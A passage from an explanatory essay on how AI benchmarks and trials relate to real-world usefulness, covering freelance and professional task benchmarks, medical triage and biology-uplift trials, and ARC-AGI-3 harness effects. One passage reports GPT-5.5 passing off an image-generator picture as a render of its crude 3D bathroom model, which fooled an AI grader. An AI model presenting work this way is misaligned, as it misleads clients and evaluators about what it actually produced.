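M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the time the model takes, R the time to review its work, w the share of tasks on which its work is good enough and H the time the professional would need alone. In the study, H averages 404 minutes and R averages 109. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes, and the researchers use its win rate of 39% for w. This gives

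4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

GPT-5 alone is 90 times faster than the professional, but after checking and rework, it saves only about 11% of the professional's time. With GPT-4o, which has a win rate of 12.5%, the combined process is slower than working without a model. A model as fast as GPT-5 would need a win rate of about 28% to break even. These figures are calculated, and nobody timed professionals working this way. They probably understate the benefit where a flawed draft can be repaired, and they leave out the harm from catastrophic mistakes that the reviewer misses.

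The grading has weaknesses too. Two experts agreed in only 71% of cases, and some graders could probably guess which deliverable came from a model, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Some failures came from the set-up. Black squares appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDF files, and a prompt telling it to check its files as images removed them. That prompt and other changes to the set-up raised its win rate by five percentage points.

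### Would a client accept the project?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including architectural plans, product animations and music arrangements. On average, a project took 29 hours and cost $633, although half cost $200 or less. The model receives the client's brief and files, and evaluators compare its result with the freelancer's.

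Three evaluators judge whether the model's work on each project satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's, and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The evaluators look at the work as a whole because Mazeika and colleagues found that a deliverable could meet every item on a checklist and still fall below professional standards.

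The best system at launch, the commercial agent Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects. Many failures were basic, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Across all systems, 45.6% of deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% contained corrupted files. Some had more than one of these problems.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. With 240 projects, the margin of error on 15.8% is about 4.6 points either way. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is probably real, but Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard, gives the same scores but no confidence intervals.

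Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% comes from better testing conditions. At launch, systems had an hour per project, and the testing environment lacked much of the relevant software, as Brand and Burnham point out. The newer models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that gave criticism until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety doesn't report how the older models would do under these conditions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after an earlier upgrade to the testing setup, so some of the later rise probably comes from better models.

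Judging the work is hard. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time at launch, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because hardly anything passed. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the deliverables would also agree about 94% of the time. An evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, while a GDPval comparison took more than an hour.

The Center for AI Safety built an AI grader that matched human graders' automation rate on four older systems but was too lenient on two newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human graders, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver a realistic picture of it. Its 3D model was crude, so it made the picture with an image generator. To notice this, a grader has to open the 3D file and compare it with the picture.

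### Why the two scores are so far apart

In February 2026, the top scores were 74% on GDPval and about 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Different models held these records, but the gap was similar for a single model. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest effort setting and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index at medium effort.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Written by experts, based on their work | Mostly projects that freelancers had done for clients |
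| Typical output | Reports, emails, spreadsheets | Designs, 3D models, video, audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What graders decide | Which deliverable is better | Whether a client would accept it in place of the freelancer's |
| Best at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Later result | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, mid-2026) |

The different questions graders were asked probably explain little of this. Both benchmarks give credit for work as good as a professional's. A slightly weaker deliverable that a client would still accept loses on GDPval but might pass on the Remote Labor Index.

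Project length is a more obvious explanation, and Brand and Burnham mention it. On GDPval, models win less often on longer tasks. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success didn't fall on projects that took people longer. Models failed at some jobs that a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music, and took only minutes to finish others that would take a person hours.

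The kind of output seems to matter more. The few successes at launch were mainly in audio, simple images, writing and code for charts. Most projects needed a model to operate graphics or design software and then look at the result, which models did badly. Popular programs such as Photoshop don't run on the test system, so the models had to use substitutes, which may have made their performance worse. Brand and Burnham therefore suspected that the early scores understated what the models could do.

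A buyer who wants reports written would learn more from GDPval, and one who wants animations would learn more from the Remote Labor Index. Both benchmarks supply everything the model needs at the start and allow no questions, so neither covers work in which much of the difficulty is finding out what the client wants. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out hints such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would imply that people delegate more of their tasks to AI, not that AI could take over whole jobs.

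### More code, but few more releases

Evidence from outside benchmarks can show whether AI-assisted work reaches anyone. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier and compared what the two did next.

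The researchers looked at several stages of production. A commit is a saved bundle of code changes, a pull request is a request for others to review changes and add them to a project, and a release is a packaged version of the software. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: programs that complete code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

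| Activity | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Commits | +180% |
| Pull requests | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +50% |
| Releases | +30% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by bottlenecks. AI speeds up the writing of code, but people still have to review it and decide what to release. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one can do little to replace the other. A simplified version of their model shows what this implies. Let A be the amount of code arriving at a stage and H the human effort there, both starting at 1, and suppose that they matter equally:

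output = ((A⁻³ + H⁻³) ÷ 2)^(−1/3)

If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

The researchers also examined the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. A growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The apps may be poor, or users may need more time to discover them, and the data don't show which.

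This evidence reflects the combined effect of developers, their tools and their customers, so it doesn't measure how much of the models' code was usable. Some good code could still be waiting for review. Commits are also an uneven unit of work, since an agent may save its changes more often than a person would. The researchers matched developers on past activity and ran the same analysis on non-AI tools as a check, but the developers had chosen to use AI, and some may have adopted it just as they were about to get busier. The data on software quality are indirect and cover little of the software that companies write for their own use.

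### Research that the original authors rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed most of the human steps. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model had changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and powerful processors for experiments. The agents could use the internet but couldn't look up the answers, because they hadn't been published.

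The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, repairing faults in their computing environment and producing complete papers. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They called the first agent's choice of experiments "bizarre" and criticised the second for concluding from a few failed attempts that no solution of that type existed.

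According to the logs, both agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to the original authors' own, but discarded them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The first agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts weren't good enough, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A benchmark that scored only whether the code worked and the experiments were completed would have missed these failures.

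The result in this study is easier to attribute to the agent, meaning the model and its harness, because no human colleague worked on the paper with it. The researchers stepped in three times, to fix a fault in the harness, allow an extra day and ask for clearer writing. They also reran one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw most of the same problems, though that agent used its whole budget in about two days and found a real dataset to work with. This makes it less likely that one faulty harness caused all the problems. The instructions may still have contributed, since they required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had found nothing worth publishing.

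Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed at research. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Unlike the maintainer study, this one had no human work as a baseline. To find out how much of the low scores came from the reviewers' strictness, the researchers would have needed to have them also grade a human team's paper on the same question, without telling them who had written which.

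## Do a model's scores carry over to the people who use it?

A benchmark usually tests a model on its own and gives it a complete question. When people ask a model for help, the result also depends on them, because they have to supply the right facts, recognise a good answer and act on it. A patient who forgets to mention a stiff neck, or who reads the right advice and ignores it, may gain nothing from a model that passes medical exams.

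Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than without it. To measure it, researchers randomly assign people to do the task with or without the model and compare the two groups. If people chose for themselves, the groups might differ in other ways, such as how used they are to computers. Let p₁ be the success rate with the model and p₀ the rate without it. Researchers may report the uplift as a difference (p₁ − p₀), a ratio (p₁ ÷ p₀) or an odds ratio:

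[p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]

The ratio of two success rates can look very different from their odds ratio. If a model raises the success rate from 50% to 80%, the ratio of the rates is 1.6 but the odds ratio is 4.

### The Oxford medical trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether language models help people decide what to do about symptoms. The paper came out as a preprint in April 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Andrew Bean, its first author, also led the review of 445 benchmarks.

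The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them up to two of ten scenarios, which included a common cold, gallstones and bleeding around the brain. Participants played the patient, chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions without knowing the intended answers.

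One group used GPT-4o, one used Meta's Llama 3 and one used Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group produced 600 answers.

The researchers also gave the full text of the scenarios directly to the models. On average, 94.9% of the models' answers included at least one relevant condition and 56.3% included the right level of care. In each of the three groups of people using the same models, fewer than 34.5% of answers included a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% included the right level of care.

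The control group chose care about as well as the people with models did, and was better at naming relevant conditions. Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times theirs (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If people with models named a relevant condition in about a third of their answers, the control group did so in about 47%.

The researchers' scoring of conditions may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. An answer passed if it included any condition on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones, so a longer answer had more chances to pass. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The choice of care doesn't have this problem, since everyone picked one option. On that measure, GPT-4o and Command R+ still did better alone than with users. For Llama 3, the difference could be due to chance.

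Participants were also imagining their symptoms. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* quotes this objection from Ethan Goh, who leads a group at Stanford University that evaluates medical AI. People who are really ill might do better than the participants because they can answer follow-up questions about how they feel, or worse because they may be too frightened to think clearly.

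### Where the conversations broke down

The researchers searched the conversations to see whether the model had ever mentioned a relevant condition.

| Share with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

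On average, the share falls from 95% to 69% when a participant, not the researchers, describes the problem. It then falls by at least half between the conversation and the final answer.

Missing information explains much of the first fall. The researchers read 30 conversations, and in 16 of them the participant's opening message gave only part of what the model needed. In seven of those, the participant added more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Doctors deal with this by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors reached after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient matched the final one.

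The models made mistakes too. In one conversation, a model recommended calling both a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number. In what the researchers call an extreme case, two participants sent very similar messages describing symptoms of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The researchers treat this as inconsistency, but only the participant who was told to seek emergency care had said that the headache came on suddenly. The other may not have known that this detail mattered.

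Participants also had trouble recognising good suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

The researchers also tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, the medical exam benchmark. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

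They also replaced the participants with simulated patients. They gave GPT-4o a scenario and told it to play a patient with no medical knowledge, use simple language, invent no symptoms and consult another model. In 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3% of the time, clearly better than real people did.

The simulated patients were also too alike. The researchers ran each combination of scenario and model ten times. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did. That is to be expected when one model plays every patient from the same text. Real participants left out different facts, asked different questions and trusted the answers to different degrees. One withheld information on purpose to check the model's suggestions later.

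The simulation barely showed which scenarios people find hard. If it had, it could have been useful despite being too optimistic. In scenarios where simulated patients did 10 points better at choosing care, real people did only about 2 to 3 points better, and for naming conditions there was no relationship. With ten scenarios per model, these estimates are rough and could miss a moderate relationship.

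### Written tests of virology

Biologists face a similar question about whether models could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus, and developers weigh the answer when they set safety thresholds. Much of the evidence comes from written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the research organisation SecureBio, contains questions about how to solve problems that come up in virology laboratories. Each question has a list of statements, and an answer counts only if it selects exactly the correct ones. With five statements, a random guess has a 1 in 32 chance of being right.

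*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gives the experts' average on this test as 22.2%. It also cites the test's original paper, in which the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in the experts' own specialisms. A related test covers pathogens that biosecurity experts chose because someone might use them as weapons. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61% on that test, against 31% for experts.

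Other written tests are less favourable to the models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results for 108 questions that describe a faulty laboratory procedure and ask the model to explain in its own words how to fix it. Every model scored below the median expert's 42%, although the same models beat the average human score on a set of virology questions.

Zhang and colleagues measured uplift on written tests like these. They gave 57 novices tasks from eight sets of biology questions and computer exercises, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Some used several language models and the internet, and others used only the internet. After statistical adjustment, the models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The researchers describe this as "4.16× more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats the claim. But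 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4, which is still a large uplift.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, more than the experts' 22.2%. The comparison with experts is weak, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices may have had longer. On the pathogen test, novices with models scored 41.3%, almost the same as the models' own average of 41.1%, so they could have reached that score by copying the models' answers. On a molecular biology test, they scored 25.3% while the best model alone scored 49.2%, so they would have done better by copying that model's answers.

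Novices with models outscored the best model alone on one of the eight sets, the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, by 27.8% to 21.1%. The researchers see this as a benefit of working together, but they also report that a few participants found the questions online.

### Novices in the laboratory

A person can't complete a laboratory procedure by copying out an answer, so Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks used harmless materials and together modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone had internet access and four hours of training in using language models, but only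 half could use the models during the trial.

That half had access to the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that block dangerous questions, so those filters can't explain the result. The researchers who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. People with models also got further through the procedures. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of people with models than without.

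Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why the models did well on written tests but helped little here. Experts write the test questions and include the relevant details in technical language, but novices may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Some skills are also hard to learn from text, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Finally, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, whereas 172 of the 279 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test come with images, according to *Beam Model Technical Report*.

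### What does a 1.4-fold effect mean?

So few people completed the core tasks that one more success in the model group would have almost evened the rates. Hong and colleagues therefore also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical analysis that allows for differences in task difficulty and in people's skill. They estimated that the models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

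Suppose that 20% of novices complete such a task with the internet alone. The estimate implies that 28% would complete it with models, but the interval runs from 15% to 52%. The models could therefore make novices less successful, perhaps by sending them down wrong paths, or more than double the number who succeed. The researchers calculate an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive, which leaves about a one in seven chance that the models made no difference or made novices less successful. They chose this analysis after they had planned the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

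The trial was too small to settle the question. When planning it, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of participants would complete the core tasks without models and 40.4% with them. At the completion rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If models raised the core-task completion rate from 6.6% to 9.4%, a 1.42-fold increase, a trial would need roughly 1,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

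So the trial makes a very large average effect unlikely for these models and these users, but it isn't evidence that language models don't help novices in the laboratory, or that they help by 42%. Part of the funding came from industry through the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by AI developers. The forum had a representative on the advisory board, but the researchers say funders had no authority over the design.

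### Which measure suits which use?

The right test depends on who will do the work.

| Use | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| The model works on its own | The model's success in the harness it will run in | The person or system it would replace |
| A novice uses the model | Novices' success at the whole task | Novices with their usual tools |
| An expert uses the model | Experts' success at the whole task | Experts without the model, and the model alone |

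If a hospital's software sent complete patient records to a model, the 94.9% from the Oxford trial would be more relevant than the 34.5%. The model's own score would also be more relevant in biology if software agents took over steps that people now do by hand. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that such agents have already beaten the median expert on tasks in laboratory automation, and a test of novices with pipettes would not measure that ability.

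Results for novices don't carry over to trained users. In a randomised trial described in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students found the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases with a model and 32.4% without. They read written cases, so they didn't have to work out which symptoms to mention, and they knew enough to judge the answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* predicts that people with some university training in biology will gain more than novices for similar reasons. But the Oxford researchers cite a study in which doctors with a model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and both did worse than the model alone.

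### Would newer models or better interfaces close the gap?

The models in both trials are now old. An OpenAI spokesperson, citing internal data, told CNA that the company's current models are much better at health questions than the one in the Oxford trial, which it has retired. The Oxford researchers agree that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but they doubt that this would necessarily help users.

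Judging by the study's figures, more medical knowledge would do little for naming conditions, since the models already did this 95% of the time when given the full scenario. A chatbot that asked better questions could help more. But even if it mentioned a relevant condition in 95% of conversations, and participants still kept at most half of these suggestions, no more than about 48% of their answers would include one. The control group achieved about the same without a model. To do better, the chatbot would also have to help people recognise the right suggestion. Better models could make a large difference in choosing the level of care, however, because the models alone were right only 56.3% of the time.

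*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot that asks for details before it answers. In a randomised comparison, participants rated it as more helpful and relevant than an ordinary chatbot. However, people may give high ratings to a conversation that leaves them with the wrong answer.

One of the Oxford researchers, a family doctor, argues in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that tests of newer systems show the same problems. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites one such test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for health questions. The product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have treated at home. This is evidence against relying on its advice about urgency, but the test used prepared cases, so it doesn't show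 whether real users now do better with a chatbot than without one.

A larger trial in China could help to answer that. Veeva's registry entry, *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, lists 6,360 planned participants. According to Syfrah, another trial listing, they answer a medical question unaided, then consult either a search engine or a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and answer again. Comparing the two answers will show how much each person gained. The registered rules exclude anyone who finishes in under three minutes with the search engine or under six with the model, which could favour the model by removing its most careless users.

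In biology, scores on written tests have kept rising. The lowest-scoring of the 13 models in *Beam Model Technical Report* got 48.3% on the pathogen test, above the 41.1% average of the 2025 models that Zhang and colleagues tested. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared, and the September 2026 review still relies on Hong and colleagues' results. Newer models may give fewer wrong DNA sequences, which would remove one of the obstacles novices met, but novices would still have to learn to keep their cells alive.

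## Does failing a test show that a model cannot do the task?

A model that solves a task without guessing or copying the answer has shown that it can do the task under at least one set of conditions. Showing that it cannot is much harder, because "cannot" covers every prompt, tool and computing budget that anyone might try. Let s(c) be the model's success rate under conditions c, and r the lowest rate that would count as being able to do the task. Then the model

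- can do the task if s(c) ≥ r for some c
- cannot do the task if s(c) < r for every c

A test covers only a few sets of conditions, with a limited number of attempts at each. If a model fails all of n independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. This upper limit is 26% after 10 failures, 11% after 25 and 3% after 100.

### Performance and competence

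Cognitive scientists describe this problem using the terms competence and performance, which the linguist Noam Chomsky made famous in 1965. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains competence as a speaker's idealised knowledge of a language's grammar, and performance as how that knowledge shows up in actual speech, with all its constraints. Psychologists now apply the terms to abilities in general. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes an exam by cheating, which is performance without competence, and one who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. Psychologists who study people watch for both cases, but the paper argues that researchers who study language models almost always watch only for the first.

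A model can fail a test because of how the test is given, even if it can do the task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a base model, one that has learned only to continue text, taking a test about what a person with a false belief will do. The model may be unable to answer in the required format but still assign a higher probability to the right ending than to the wrong one. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating these probabilities as the model's competence and its answers to prompts as its performance, though it notes that researchers disagree about whether the distinction is useful for AI. Comparisons with people can also be unfair, since human participants often get instructions and practice rounds that models don't.

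The distinction is easy to abuse, because a model's defenders can blame any failure on the conditions. To prevent this, testers have to decide which demands are part of the ability. In an extreme example from *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning*, someone whose view is blocked hasn't lost the capacity to read. Most real cases are less clear, such as whether remembering your earlier reasoning is part of being good at a puzzle game, or whether writing out a thousand moves without a mistake is part of being able to reason.

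### ARC-AGI-3 and the two harnesses

The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Each task is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), states that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. A typical person may not be able to solve them all.

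The score depends on efficiency as well as success. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model needs a actions, the model's score for the level is

(h ÷ a)²

with a cap for models that are much faster than people. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. At five times as many it would get 4%, and ARC Prize stops the attempt there. Later levels also count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth only a fifteenth of the total.

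The best score on ARC-AGI-3 at release was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. A model would score about that much if it matched a person's efficiency on the first level of 4 of the 55 games used for such tests and completed nothing else. Opus 4.6 did badly, but the paper also had evidence that it could do better. ARC Prize had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, and then tried these on the others. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. It could evidently read the grid and use the controls. But people had supplied part of the strategy, and ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to test whether a model can find a strategy by itself.

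In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol model had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI reran the public games with the reasoning kept and with compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on those games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. The company benefits from higher scores, but it uses the same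 two settings in its own products, and they contain no advice about how to play.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it in two harnesses. The Standard harness is a minimal interface that is the same for every developer's model, and it carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness lets the model use the memory features its developer built. For Astra, these are compaction and hidden reasoning that persists between requests. The table shows the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* at each setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

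| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the small differences within the last column mean little.

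ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models because every model gets the same interface. It also believes that a future system with general intelligence should solve the games with only its own notes. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although they came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, so most of the progress since Sol was real. Comparing 99.9% with Sol's 38.3% would be no better, because OpenAI used the public games and ARC Prize used a private set, and ARC Prize's documents are inconsistent about which set is harder.

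The 99.9% score shows that Astra can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games of this kind. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. Astra's shortfall in the Standard harness is therefore probably due to trouble keeping track of a long game through written notes, rather than trouble understanding the game. That is still a weakness for anyone who uses the model through an interface that keeps only its notes.

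The March scores are harder to reinterpret because the paper doesn't include a second score for Opus 4.6 with better memory but no other help. Strands Agents, a maker of agent software, claims that the later Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the Strands harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. Such claims need checking because ARC Prize has published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

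### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, a group at Apple made a much broader claim about what models can't do. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made larger step by step. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

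The models had up to 64,000 tokens and no tools. The researchers ran each puzzle size 25 times and checked every move with a simulator. Accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles passed a certain size, which for Tower of Hanoi was around seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also began to write out less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The researchers suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

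Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Claude Opus mostly wrote. One objection was that long solutions exceed the token limit, since a 13-disk solution needs some 82,000 tokens at about ten per move. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped everything above 12 disks. But a solution for eight disks needs only about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit. He suggests that models choose to stop early, and cites one that wrote that it was stopping to keep the answer short. This may explain some failures but not wrong moves, and with eight disks the first error typically came at around move 40 of 255.

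Small slips can add up to failure on longer puzzles, but a constant error rate doesn't fit the data well. If a model gets each move right with probability q, independently of the others, it completes M moves with probability q^M. At q = 99.7%, it would solve five disks 91% of the time, eight disks 46% and ten disks 5%. Lawsen mentions a version of this argument without endorsing it. However, a first error around move 40 implies that roughly one move in 40 is wrong. A model with that error rate would solve five disks less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had near-perfect accuracy there, so errors seem to have become more frequent as the puzzle grew.

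Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether randomness in the models' word choices caused the collapse, by running DeepSeek-R1 without it. The model still collapsed at eight disks. With the usual randomness, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk attempts and collapsed at nine. The effect was far larger on the block puzzle, where adding randomness moved the collapse from four blocks to 30 and so raised the model's apparent limit more than sevenfold.

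Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was stronger. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so the researchers had counted unsolvable cases as failures by the models. They have removed these cases too, but reply that most models already failed with three pairs.

Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy from a small number of trials. So the models knew the method, though they may have memorised a program, since programs for Tower of Hanoi are standard in textbooks. Shojaee and colleagues had ruled out tools for this reason, to see whether a model could carry out the steps itself.

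Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both puzzles again with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep each answer short, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request where the last one ended. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together in dialogue did worse. They struggled with as few as four disks and often moved disks back and forth within the rules. In River Crossing, using only solvable versions, the researchers found that the model reliably managed 100 pairs with a boat for four. Its hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work. These results are rough because they come from one model and ten trials per version, but they show that a larger puzzle isn't always harder.

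The evidence supports only a narrow version of the original claim. Several reasoning models of 2025 could not reliably write out a long Tower of Hanoi solution move by move, even with enough room and with the method in the prompt. The River Crossing results for six or more pairs are void. The suggestion of fundamental barriers goes well beyond the evidence, because the experiments used only four puzzles, allowed one way of answering and gave the models no tools. They also don't show what went wrong in the failed attempts. A later study, *LEAD* (2026), has the model write down the position after every move, so researchers can tell whether it chose a bad move or lost track of the disks.

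### FrontierMath's wrong answers

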